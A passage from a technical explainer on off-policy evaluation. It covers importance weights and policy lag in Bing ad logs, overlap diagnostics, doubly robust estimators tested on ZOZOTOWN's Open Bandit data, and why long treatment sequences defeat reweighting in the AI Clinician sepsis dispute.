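We can express the distance between the two Bing policies as policy lag by assuming that each update cuts the average reserve by another 18% and keeps the same relative spread. For log-normal multipliers, the mean squared weight is exp((ln ρ)² / 0.3²), where ρ is the new average reserve divided by the old one. The last column of the table assumes that R is about the fifth-largest of 22 million weights and that clipping sets weights above R to zero.

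| Updates since the log | Average reserve, relative to the log | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Probability lost to clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.5 | 14 million | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 67% | 5.8 | 3.8 million | 0.01% |
| 3 | 55% | 51 | 430,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 1,100 | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 37% | 56,000 | 390 | 4% |
| 6 | 30% | 6.9 million | 3 | 14% |

The loss accelerates because the exponent grows with the square of the number of updates. For an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a page got an ad click, the last column also gives the width of the inner interval. That width is negligible after three updates and 14 percentage points after six.

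In the plots of Bottou and colleagues, the inner intervals also widen sharply once the reserve leaves the range that the randomization explored. Revenue has the widest intervals of the three measures because a few very competitive queries have high prices.

More pages from the same policy would help only a little. With ten times as many, the fifth-largest weight would be higher, so clipping would remove 7% of the sixth update's probability instead of 14%. If the team instead centred the random multipliers on the third update's reserve, the original 22 million pages would be enough to reduce this loss to 0.1%. For actions the old policy never took, the inner interval does not close, however many records the team collects from that policy.

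### Weighting by the ads shown

An analyst can answer more questions with the same log by basing the weights on the ads the user saw. Users don't see the reserve, so it affects their clicks only through the ads on the page. Many multipliers produce the same ads. Bottou and colleagues therefore replaced the density of the multiplier with the probability of the displayed set of ads under the new and old policies.

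Suppose a page shows the same two mainline ads for every multiplier below 0.8, and the new policy halves the average reserve. Weighting by the multiplier gives this page a weight of 57 if the engine drew a multiplier of 0.4, 10 if it drew 0.5 and 0.8 if it drew 0.7. Weighting by the ads gives 3.5 in all three cases, because the new policy shows these two ads 96% of the time and the old one 28% of the time.

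This change made the inner intervals much narrower and extended the range of reserves for which the team could give accurate estimates. It requires knowing how the system turns a reserve into a set of ads, which the operator knows. It also requires that the reserve affect the outcome only through those ads. Revenue doesn't meet this condition because the reserve also affects the price of a click. For revenue, the team therefore based the weights on both the ads and the prices of the ones users clicked.

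A team choosing between two new versions can also estimate their difference directly by weighting each outcome by the difference of the two importance weights. At Bing, the daily variation in clicks was much larger than the difference between two variants of the system. Subtracting a prediction based on the time of day from each outcome removes much of this shared noise, and even a poor prediction doesn't bias the result.

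### Checking whether a log can still answer

An average weight well below 1 is a warning sign that the target policy may choose actions the logging policy never could. Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence as the share of the target policy's probability that falls on actions the logging policy had zero probability of choosing. The expected average of the unclipped weights plus this share equals 1, so if the weights average 0.7, the estimated share is 30%. The calculation uses only the logged propensities, so it works even if nobody can run the old policy any more.

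This estimate can be noisy. If the smallest positive propensity is 0.01, Sachdeva and colleagues' worst-case guarantee requires about 7.4 million records to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Fewer records are usually enough in practice. But if the shop's old version sent B with probability 0.01, the average weight of 1,000 records would have a standard deviation of 0.28, so an average of 0.7 would not be unusual even with complete overlap.

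The support divergence also doesn't measure how the missing probability is distributed across customers or how valuable those customers are. A divergence of 2% may mean that the log has no information about 2% of the customers, and those may be the most valuable ones. The measure counts actions as fully covered even if the old policy took them only once in a million cases.

A second test, from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. It uses the largest fifth of the weights or the largest 3√n, whichever is fewer. For a log of n = 1,000 records, that is 95 weights. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, is larger for heavier tails. The fitted distribution has a finite mean and variance if k̂ is below 0.5, a finite mean but infinite variance if k̂ is at least 0.5 but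 below 1, and an infinite mean if k̂ is 1 or more.

Their method then replaces each of these weights with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, capped at the largest original weight. This stabilises the estimate with less bias than a single cap for all weights. In simulations, the smoothed estimates were useful up to a k̂ of about 0.7 and unreliable above it. Ten times as many records would normally divide the variance by ten, but in those simulations they divided it by about seven at a k̂ of 0.5 and by only four at 0.7.

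The current rule is stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the threshold for k̂ as 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) for n records, with a maximum of 0.7. The threshold is 0.5 for 100 records, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where the analyst can usually simulate more draws. But Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in the final version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, describe k̂ as useful for any Monte Carlo estimator, that is, any average over random draws.

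Under an approximation for log-normal tails, k̂ is about 0.5 after three of the hypothetical Bing updates and passes 0.7 between the fourth and the fifth. The effective sample size falls from 20,000 to 390 between those two updates, so 0.7 is a sensible threshold here.

However, k̂ is computed only from the weights in the log. Suppose Bing had never used a multiplier below 0.6. After six updates, over 99% of the target policy's probability would be on multipliers the engine had never used. But the largest weight in the log would be below 0.2 and the tail would end abruptly, so k̂ would not indicate a problem. The average weight would be about 0.01, which would indicate one, so an analyst needs both tests.

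There are smaller gaps too. The shop has only two offers, so there are only two different weights and no tail to fit. k̂ can also change as the log grows. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, it fell from 0.64 with 100 draws to −0.28 with many more. A few large weights do little harm if their outcomes are near zero, so Vehtari and colleagues recommend also computing k̂ for the weights multiplied by the outcomes.

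### What to do about missing overlap

The simplest response is to change the target policy. If version 1 never sent B to customers with more than five past orders, the shop can let version 5 send them A and evaluate this modified version without bias. The estimate is useful only if the shop deploys the modified version. In Sachdeva and colleagues' training experiments, forbidding all unseen actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action.

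Limiting the total probability of unseen actions worked better. Sachdeva's group imposes the limit by adding a constant to every reward before weighting, which makes training sensitive to the average weight. They choose the constant using a separate part of the log. On CIFAR10, a dataset of images in ten classes, the resulting policies classified 88.4% of test images correctly when 43% of the actions were missing from the log, and 84.7% when 81% were missing.

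Bottou and colleagues reach a similar goal by training on the clipped estimate. When outcomes are non-negative, this estimate is a lower bound on the true value, so a candidate policy can't raise its estimate by placing probability where the log has almost no data.

If the shop has to evaluate version 5 unchanged, it can fill the gap with an outcome model's predictions. The bias is the model's average error on the unseen actions, multiplied by the probability version 5 gives them. If that probability is 0.3 and the predictions are ten percentage points too high, the estimate is three points too high, however long the log is. A doubly robust estimator has the same weakness, because the log has no records of those actions to correct the model with. When Sachdeva and colleagues weakened their reward models by withholding input features, the methods that relied on predictions lost much of their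 accuracy, while the limit on unseen actions was unaffected.

The more cautious option is to report bounds, using Khan and colleagues' assumption that outcomes change gradually. Each situation with data limits the possible outcome in a situation without data, and the analyst keeps the tightest limits. In the earlier example, the return rate could change by at most two percentage points per order, so the data on customers with five past orders limited B's return rate at eight orders to between 54% and 66%. If B's logged return rate at twelve orders is 50%, the rate at eight can be at most 58%, which narrows the range from twelve percentage points to four.

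Khan and colleagues prove that this simple calculation gives the narrowest bounds possible under the assumption as the log grows. In two partly simulated applications, the bounds contained the true value and were narrower than those without the assumption. The analyst still has to choose how fast the outcome may change and how to measure the distance between situations, and can't use the log to confirm either choice for situations missing from it.

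Sometimes a team doesn't need to know the value of the distant policy. Bottou and colleagues point out that a team can still tell from its log whether a small step from the logging policy towards the target would raise or lower the outcome, and how quickly. The weights stay moderate because the step stays within the range that the old policy explored. After taking the step, the team collects a new log centred closer to the target. Bottou and colleagues recommend repeating these steps, with a minimum level of exploration in every round, over collecting more records with the old settings.

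## Fashion recommendations at ZOZOTOWN: doubly robust estimates checked against live results

Analysts who estimate a policy's value from an old log can rarely check the estimate, because most teams never run that policy alongside the one that produced the log. ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion retailer, ran two policies side by side for a week in late November 2019, choosing between them at random for each recommendation it displayed. Researchers can therefore use either policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the clicks the other policy actually received. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2020) published more than 26 million of these records and used them to compare the common estimators, most of which are versions of the doubly robust estimator.

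### A prediction plus a correction

The doubly robust estimator starts from an outcome model m̂(x, a), which predicts the outcome of every action in every situation. An analyst can fit one to the log by ordinary regression. The model's prediction for the target policy in situation x is

m̂(x, π) = Σₐ π(a | x) × m̂(x, a)

Averaging this over the logged situations already gives an estimate, known as the direct method. It is only as good as the model. The log shows how good that is, because each record has a residual, the observed outcome minus the prediction for the recorded action. Weighting the residuals by the importance weights gives the model's average error for the actions the target policy would take, and adding this to the prediction gives the doubly robust estimate:

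estimate = (1/n) Σ [m̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Survey statisticians used this construction in the 1970s to deal with missing answers.

In the online shop, version 5 raises the probability of offer B from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose that in the log, 60 of the 100 customers who got B returned, as did 450 of the 900 who got A. An outcome model correctly predicts a 50% return rate for A but wrongly predicts 40% for B. Its estimate for version 5 is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, while the true value is 0.59. The model predicted 40 returns among the B customers and there were 60, so their residuals add up to 20. With a weight of 9, these residuals add 9 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.18, which brings the estimate to 0.59.

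Now suppose the model is right but the propensities are wrong, because someone entered 0.05 for offer B instead of 0.1. Each B record gets a weight of 18, and the inverse propensity estimate is an impossible 1.13. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.59, because the residuals of a correct model average zero even when their weight is doubled.

| Predicted return rate for B (truth 60%) | Propensity entered for B (truth 0.1) | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
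|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.77 |

The last row shows that the protection fails when both parts are wrong.

### The bias is a product of two errors

How far it fails follows from a short calculation for one action in one situation. Let p be the action's true probability under the old policy, p̂ the propensity the analyst uses, and Δ the model's prediction minus the true mean outcome. The prediction contributes an error of π × Δ. The action appears in a share p of the records, each with weight π/p̂ and an average residual of −Δ, so the correction contributes −π × (p/p̂) × Δ. The two sum to π × (1 − p/p̂) × Δ. Averaging over situations and actions gives the result that Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*:

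bias = E_π[(1 − p/p̂) × Δ]

If the propensities are within 10% of the truth in this sense and the predictions are off by ten percentage points on average, the bias is at most one percentage point. In the last row of the table, p/p̂ is 2 and Δ is −0.2, so the bias is 0.9 × (1 − 2) × (−0.2) = 0.18.

Underestimating a propensity can do much more harm than overestimating it. If p̂ is too high, p/p̂ lies between 0 and 1, and the correction removes part of the model's error for that action. If p̂ is less than half of p, the correction overshoots so much that the model alone would be more accurate, and p/p̂ has no upper limit.

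The calculation treats the outcome model as fixed, so the analyst has to fit it on records other than those used to correct its predictions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which extends the estimator to sequences of decisions, adds that the target policy must not depend on those records either. For logs collected while the policy kept changing, Zhan and colleagues fit the model for each record only on earlier records.

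### What a good outcome model can't remove

When the propensities are correct, the estimate is unbiased whatever the model predicts, and the model matters only for the variance. That variance is 1/n times the sum of three parts:

Var[v(x)] + E[Var₀(w × Δ | x)] + E₀[w² × σ²(x, a)]

The first part, variation between situations, and the last part, outcome noise multiplied by the squared weights, already appeared in the lower bound of Kallus and colleagues. The middle part is the model's error multiplied by the weights, which is zero if the model is correct. The last part doesn't depend on the model, so a better model can't reduce it.

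For the shop, the first part is zero because all customers respond alike. The table gives the other two parts for three old versions, with standard errors for 1,000 records. Plain inverse propensity weighting is the special case where the model always predicts zero.

| Old probability of B | Outcome noise | Model error, predicting zero | Model error, B 20 points too low | Standard error, plain weighting | Standard error, correct model |
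|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.57 | 0.29 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 0.220 | 0.139 |

Even a model that is off by 20 percentage points removes most of the avoidable variance. But when the old policy made an offer with probability 0.01, the standard error is still 14 percentage points even with a perfect model. Self-normalization did as well in this example without a model because the two offers have similar return rates.

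How much each part of the doubly robust estimator contributes depends on the kind of outcome. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine classification datasets, where the old policy guessed labels at random and the outcome was whether the guess was right. That depends mostly on the item, so the outcomes have little noise and a model can explain much of their variation. Over 500 repetitions per dataset, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than plain weighting, even though the linear outcome model was too crude to be useful alone. Classifiers trained on doubly robust estimates were also better on every dataset.

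With clicks, however, an outcome model can reduce the variance very little. If a click has probability m, the average squared outcome is m, and only m² of that comes from the mean, which a model could predict. At a click rate of 0.5%, even a perfect outcome model would remove only about half a percent of the variance that the weights create, because the rest comes from noise in the clicks.

### Why both parts get worse with age

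The model was fitted to the actions the old policy chose for each kind of customer, and the target policy may choose differently. Suppose half of the shop's customers are new and half are regulars. Version 1 sent B to half of the new customers and 2% of the regulars, and B brings back 60% of new customers but only 40% of regulars. A model that doesn't use customer type predicts about 59% for everyone, because 25 in every 26 of its B records come from new customers. Its error is one percentage point for new customers and 19 points for regulars. If version 5 sends B to 90% of both groups, a B record has a weight of 1.8 for a new customer and 45 for a regular, so the records with the larger error also get the larger weight.

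Propensity errors are also concentrated there. An estimate one percentage point too low barely changes the weight when the true propensity is 0.5, but doubles it when the true propensity is 0.02. For the regulars, (1 − p/p̂) × Δ is then −0.19, so the correction turns a 19-point overestimate into a 19-point underestimate for each B the target policy sends.

Each further update can shift the target policy toward actions with few records in the log. An analyst who expects two independent chances of a good estimate may therefore lose both at once. If the outcomes have also drifted, even a model that once fitted perfectly is wrong.

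### Two wrong models

The best-known objection to doubly robust estimation concerns this situation. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey in which about half of the answers were missing and the true mean was 210. In the terms used here, the old policy recorded each person's answer with a probability that depended on four traits, and the target policy records everyone's. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the traits, but ordinary regressions on them looked trustworthy. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and the predictions of both wrong models correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

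| Method | Typical error, 200 people | Typical error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Normalized weights alone, wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, only the propensities wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

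The typical error is the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated samples. When both models were slightly wrong, the doubly robust estimate had a far larger error than the outcome model alone, and its error grew with the sample size. A larger sample is more likely to include someone whose answer was recorded despite a fitted propensity near zero, and one such person can dominate the estimate. The median error, which a few extreme estimates barely affect, was still more than four times that of the outcome model. Kang and Schafer conclude that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

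The simulation shows a risk, but they say it doesn't represent every problem. It favoured the outcome model, which predicted well even when misspecified. The objection is also much weaker for an operator who recorded exact propensities. Only the outcome model can then be wrong, and the bias is zero, although large weights still add variance.

Kang and Schafer found that several modifications helped, such as normalizing the weights in the correction. With both models wrong and a sample of 1,000 people, sorting people into 25 groups by fitted propensity and predicted outcome, then averaging within groups, reduced the typical error to 2.53. They advise against deleting people with extreme weights, because these people provide the best information about those whose answers are missing.

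Machine learning researchers have developed three related remedies, which Saito's group later tested at ZOZOTOWN:

- Switching applies the correction only to records with a weight up to a limit τ and relies on the model for the rest. With a τ of 5 and the model that predicts 40% for B, the shop's estimate falls back to 0.41.
- Shrinkage replaces each weight w by λw / (w² + λ). With a λ of 100, a weight of 9 becomes 5.0 and a weight of 90 becomes 1.1, so the most extreme records end up counting for less than moderately unusual ones.
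- More robust fitting keeps the full weights and uses a variance-minimising outcome model, like the one described earlier for several logs. Such a model is more accurate on records with large weights, at some cost elsewhere.

Switching and shrinkage both reduce variance by relying on the model where it has the least data, so how well they work depends on how wrong the model is there. Dudík and colleagues do the same by deliberately using propensities that are too high. If the shop uses a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.1 for B, the standard error falls from 4.4 to 2.2 percentage points. But half of the model's error for B remains, which biases the estimate by 0.9 points if the model's prediction is 2 points off and by 9 points if it is 20 points off.

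### Propensities that nobody recorded

Sometimes the logs don't include the propensities and nobody can run the old code, or the decisions were made by people rather than code. The analyst then has to estimate the propensities, usually with a classifier that predicts the old policy's action from the situation.

Estimating the propensity from the log can be an advantage. In the earlier log with 110 B customers instead of the expected 100, using the true propensity of 0.1 gave an estimate of about 0.64. An analyst who didn't know the propensity would estimate it from the log as 0.11, give each B record a weight of 8.2 instead of 9, and get exactly 0.59. The estimated propensity corrects for the chance surplus of B records.

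A method that ignores this effect doesn't choose the best outcome model. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (Lee and Paik, 2024) first estimates the logging policy, then fits the outcome model that minimises the estimate's large-sample variance, taking into account that the propensities are estimates. If the model of the logging policy has the right form, this variance is the lowest in a class that includes the existing estimators. If the outcome model also has the right form, no estimator has a lower large-sample variance. Both results require a correct model of the logging policy, a condition that failed in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

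When a doubly robust estimator uses flexible models, neither the outcome model nor the estimated propensities have to be very accurate. Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimator still reaches their lower bound on the variance if both errors shrink to zero as the number of records, n, grows and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n. For a million records, 1/√n is 0.001. Two errors of about 0.016 are each well above that, but their product is about 0.00025.

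An unrecorded policy may also have changed while the data was being logged. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator from Non-stationary Logging Policy* (2021) uses the average of the changing policies as the propensity and requires only that this average converges, even if the policy itself never does. In its experiments, weighting by the average was more stable than weighting by the policy in use at the time. The adaptive trial described earlier doesn't meet this condition because its average depended on chance results early on.

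None of these results helps if the old decisions depended on something missing from the log. For example, if staff sent B to customers who had sounded interested on the phone, those customers would have returned more often anyway, and neither the classifier nor the outcome model would account for this.

### The test at ZOZOTOWN

The experiment covered three campaigns, with 80 items for all customers, 34 for men and 46 for women. Each display showed three items, and the outcome was whether the user clicked an item. One policy chose items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item based on that item's past record and shows the items with the highest draws. ZOZOTOWN had trained it for over a month beforehand, so it hardly changed during the week. In the campaign for all customers, the random policy produced 1.4 million records with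 a click rate of 0.35%, and Thompson sampling produced 12.2 million with a rate of 0.50%.

Saito and colleagues measured each estimator's error as a percentage of the other policy's observed click rate, averaged over 30 resampled logs. In a harder test, they used the first part of one policy's log to predict the other policy's click rate for the rest of the week. The table gives results for the all-customer campaign, with logistic regression as the outcome model.

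| Estimator | Random log, same period | Random log, later period | Thompson log, same period | Thompson log, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 23.4% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| Inverse propensity | 5.1% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Self-normalized | 5.1% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Doubly robust | 5.3% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Switching, τ = 10 | 9.9% | 12.1% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
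| Switching, τ = 100 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Switching, τ = 500 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Shrinkage, λ = 1,000 | 6.7% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 8.0% |
| Variance-minimising model | 5.5% | 9.2% | 2.5% | 8.8% |

Using the log's uncorrected click rate as the estimate gives errors of about 30% for the random log and 43% for the Thompson log. The outcome model alone did only slightly better, because its click predictions were barely more accurate than a constant. Weighting reduced the error to between 2% and 6%. On the random log, a 5% error is about 0.03 percentage points of click rate. The two policies differ by 0.15 percentage points, so the log was sufficient to show which policy had the higher click rate.

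Adding the outcome model to the weights didn't help. On the random log, the errors of plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were too close to distinguish, given standard deviations of more than three percentage points across the resampled logs. A random forest predicted clicks better, but using it didn't reduce the doubly robust error on that log, which was 5.6%. This is expected when click rates are so low.

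The Thompson log is harder to use because Thompson sampling rarely showed unpopular items. Some records had weights above 1,000. Since the random policy shows each of the 80 items with equal probability, Thompson sampling must have given those items a probability below 1 in 80,000. Ignoring the correction for weights above 500 reduced the doubly robust error from 6.4% to 2.1%. Large weights affect plain weighting less because a display without a click adds zero whatever its weight, while in the doubly robust estimate it subtracts the weight times the predicted click rate. Saito's group also had to compute the propensities by simulating the policy, which is imprecise for probabilities this small.

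Switching had the lowest error in both Thompson columns, but the best limit was different in each. A limit of 10 gave errors of 22% and 17%. An analyst without the live results has no reliable way to pick the limit. Saito and colleagues consider plain weighting, self-normalization and the variance-minimising model safer because their errors varied less between settings.

The error of plain weighting rose from 5.1% to 9.2% on one log and from 2.3% to 8.3% on the other when it was used to predict the later period. Part of the increase comes from having fewer records, but users' behaviour probably changed too. The outcome model's predictions stay close to the click rate of the log they came from, so they are too low for Thompson sampling and too high for the random policy. In all three campaigns, its error rose for Thompson sampling and fell for the random policy, as it would if clicks became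 more frequent towards the end of the week. The 1.3% error of switching may then be a coincidence, with an estimate that was too high for the early days happening to suit the later ones. Some of the outcome models also predicted clicks less well in the later period. The random forest fitted to the random log ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one 65% of the time in the same period and 58% of the time in the later one, compared with 50% for guessing.

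This was an easy test of an old log because the two policies ran at the same time, neither used information about the user, every item had some chance of being shown under both, and the later period was only days away. Still, in the men's campaign, plain weighting misestimated the later click rate of Thompson sampling by 20%, or about 0.13 percentage points, when the two policies differed by only 0.16 points. A retailer that only has to choose between the policies can avoid much of this error by comparing their estimates for the same days, since a general rise in clicks affects both.

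## Sepsis treatment records: why long sequences of decisions defeat reweighting

A patient in intensive care gets a new treatment decision every few hours, and survival, the outcome that matters most, is known only after the last one, whereas ZOZOTOWN could log whether a displayed item was clicked almost at once. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used records of intensive care patients to evaluate a treatment policy called the AI Clinician. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, and doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and when to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician's estimated value was far above that of the doctors, but other researchers soon questioned the estimate.

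### The records and the claimed value

Komorowski's group derived the policy from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to assign the patient's condition at each step to one of 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

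The group used 80% of the admissions to estimate how each action changes a patient's state, then computed the best action for every state. They did this 500 times, grouping the data into states differently each time, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the other 20%. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge.

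The logging policy is the clinicians' practice. Nobody recorded its propensities, so the group had to estimate them. Using self-normalized weights, they estimated the value of the clinicians' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician at 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

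A value of 84.5 implies very few deaths. The group discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives after 18 steps contributes only 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. At most about 8% of the histories that counted can have ended in death if all of them were very short, and none can have if all were 18 steps long. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. An excellent policy could explain the difference, but so could an estimate that depended on a few patients who happened to survive.

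### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

To reweight a whole history, an analyst multiplies the importance weights of all its decisions:

w = [π(a₁ | x₁) / π₀(a₁ | x₁)] × [π(a₂ | x₂) / π₀(a₂ | x₂)] × … × [π(a_H | x_H) / π₀(a_H | x_H)]

where H is the number of decisions. If the target policy always picks one action per state, every other action has a probability of zero. A single decision in which the doctor did something else then makes the whole product zero.

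Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how much data this leaves. They trained their own policy on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using 750 states and 25 actions, like the AI Clinician. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. The effective sample size, as usually calculated, is at most this count, and smaller if the weights are unequal. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

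The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because doctors have fewer chances to deviate from a policy during a short stay. When Gottesman's group evaluated a policy of never giving either treatment, it appeared to be the best. The only patients who matched it had received neither treatment, and they were less ill from the start.

Komorowski's group avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened version of their policy, which took the recommended action with probability 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 24 actions. This keeps every history in the calculation but hardly changes which ones have much influence on the estimate. If the doctors were equally likely to take the recommended action or a particular other one, taking the other one just once divides the history's weight by 0.99 / (0.01 / 24), or about 2,400.

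The second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the doses moved away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, a policy that treats at random and one that never treats. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends low doses will produce such a curve.

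### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the original paper's 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the weighting caused this. Some patients die despite the best available care, and these deaths lower the doctors' score. They barely affect the AI Clinician's score if it recommends different treatment, because those patients' histories then get almost no weight.

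They also used similar methods to train their own policy on data from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. For one patient, it recommended no treatment through several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician because the patients were different and much sicker, and the time steps were one hour instead of four.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted that, for the no-drug policy, the weighting leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that this applied to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. Where the doctors and the policy disagree, they said, the records contain little evidence about who was right, so the method favours neither. They added that in 513 of the 750 states,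 doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They also called the work a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients.

The reply is right that weighting doesn't inherently favour healthy patients. With enough data, and with states that capture how ill people are, the few very sick patients whose treatment matched would get large weights and represent the rest, but only if the log contains such patients. The 5% figure is not very reassuring, because a history has to match at every step, and the histories in MIMIC-III averaged 14.4 steps. If doctors took the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, only one 14-step history in about 16,000 would match completely, or five of the 79,073. The real number is probably higher, since doctors often repeat a treatment and some stays are short.

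Neither the original paper nor the reply gives an effective sample size, so readers can't tell how many patients the value of 84.5 depends on. They can't tell from the confidence bounds either, because the group calculated those by repeatedly resampling the patients. If every patient with a substantial weight survived, survivors will carry most of the weight in nearly every resample too.

### How the weights multiply

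The product of the weights has the right average for the same reason a single weight does. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the doctor's choices and the patient's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when one policy's probability for the history is divided by the other's, and only the ratios for the choices remain. Estimated propensities make the product less reliable, because an error of 10% in the same direction at each of 14 decisions changes the weight by a factor of 3.8.

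The trouble is the variance, which grows even if the policies are similar. Suppose that at every decision the logging policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the target policy with 0.6 and 0.4. The weight of one decision is 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean squared weight is

0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04

This 4% loss is negligible for a single decision, but over H independent decisions the mean squared weight is 1.04^H.

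| Decisions per history | Median weight | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 9,615 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 6,756 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 1,407 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 | 198 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 2,550 | 4 |

The average weight is 1 in every row. But at 200 decisions the median is below 0.02, so a few histories with very large weights must bring the average up to 1.

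Policy lag quickly makes this worse. If each update raises the probability of the first action by 0.02, starting from 0.5, then after one update 10,000 old histories of 100 decisions have an effective sample size of about 8,500. After five updates it is 198, and after ten it is less than one, because the mean squared weight is about 2.8 million. With only one decision per record, it would still be about 8,600 after ten updates.

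### How many histories are enough

The mean squared weight somewhat exaggerates the problem because rare, extreme weights dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, analyze typical errors instead. They show that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation requires about e^D records, and that about this many are enough. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over histories that the target policy would produce.

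For one decision in the example, D is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201. For a sequence, D is the sum of the decisions' divergences, each averaged over the situations that would arise under the target policy. For 100 decisions, D is 2.01 and e^D is about 7.5. For 200, D is 4.03 and e^D is about 56. Adding divergences multiplies the required number of records, so this measure also grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

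These numbers are far below 50 and 2,550 because they concern the average absolute error, not the mean squared error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains that the sample needed to control the mean squared error is proportional to another divergence, χ², which equals the mean of the squared weights minus one. The average absolute error can be moderate with fewer records, even where the mean squared error is infinite.

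Nor is e^D a comfortable sample size. The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, includes a margin t. If the log has n = e^(D + t) histories, the average weight misses its true value of 1 by an expected amount of at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w > D + t/2)

where P is the probability under the target policy. The margin has to cover the variation in log w, whose standard deviation at 200 decisions is about 2.8, or a factor of 17 in the weight itself. A log of 56 histories is therefore still too small in this example. With many fewer than e^D histories, a matching inequality shows that the average weight will probably be far below 1, so the check described earlier for single decisions is useful here too.

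The divergence D grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the required margin grows only with its square root. To keep D constant over a longer sequence, a target policy has to stay closer to the logging policy. With four times as many decisions, its probabilities can shift only half as far. If the logging policy chooses between two options with equal probability, a target policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 over 400 decisions has the same divergence, 2.0, as one that uses 0.6 and 0.4 over 100.

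### Ways to shorten the product

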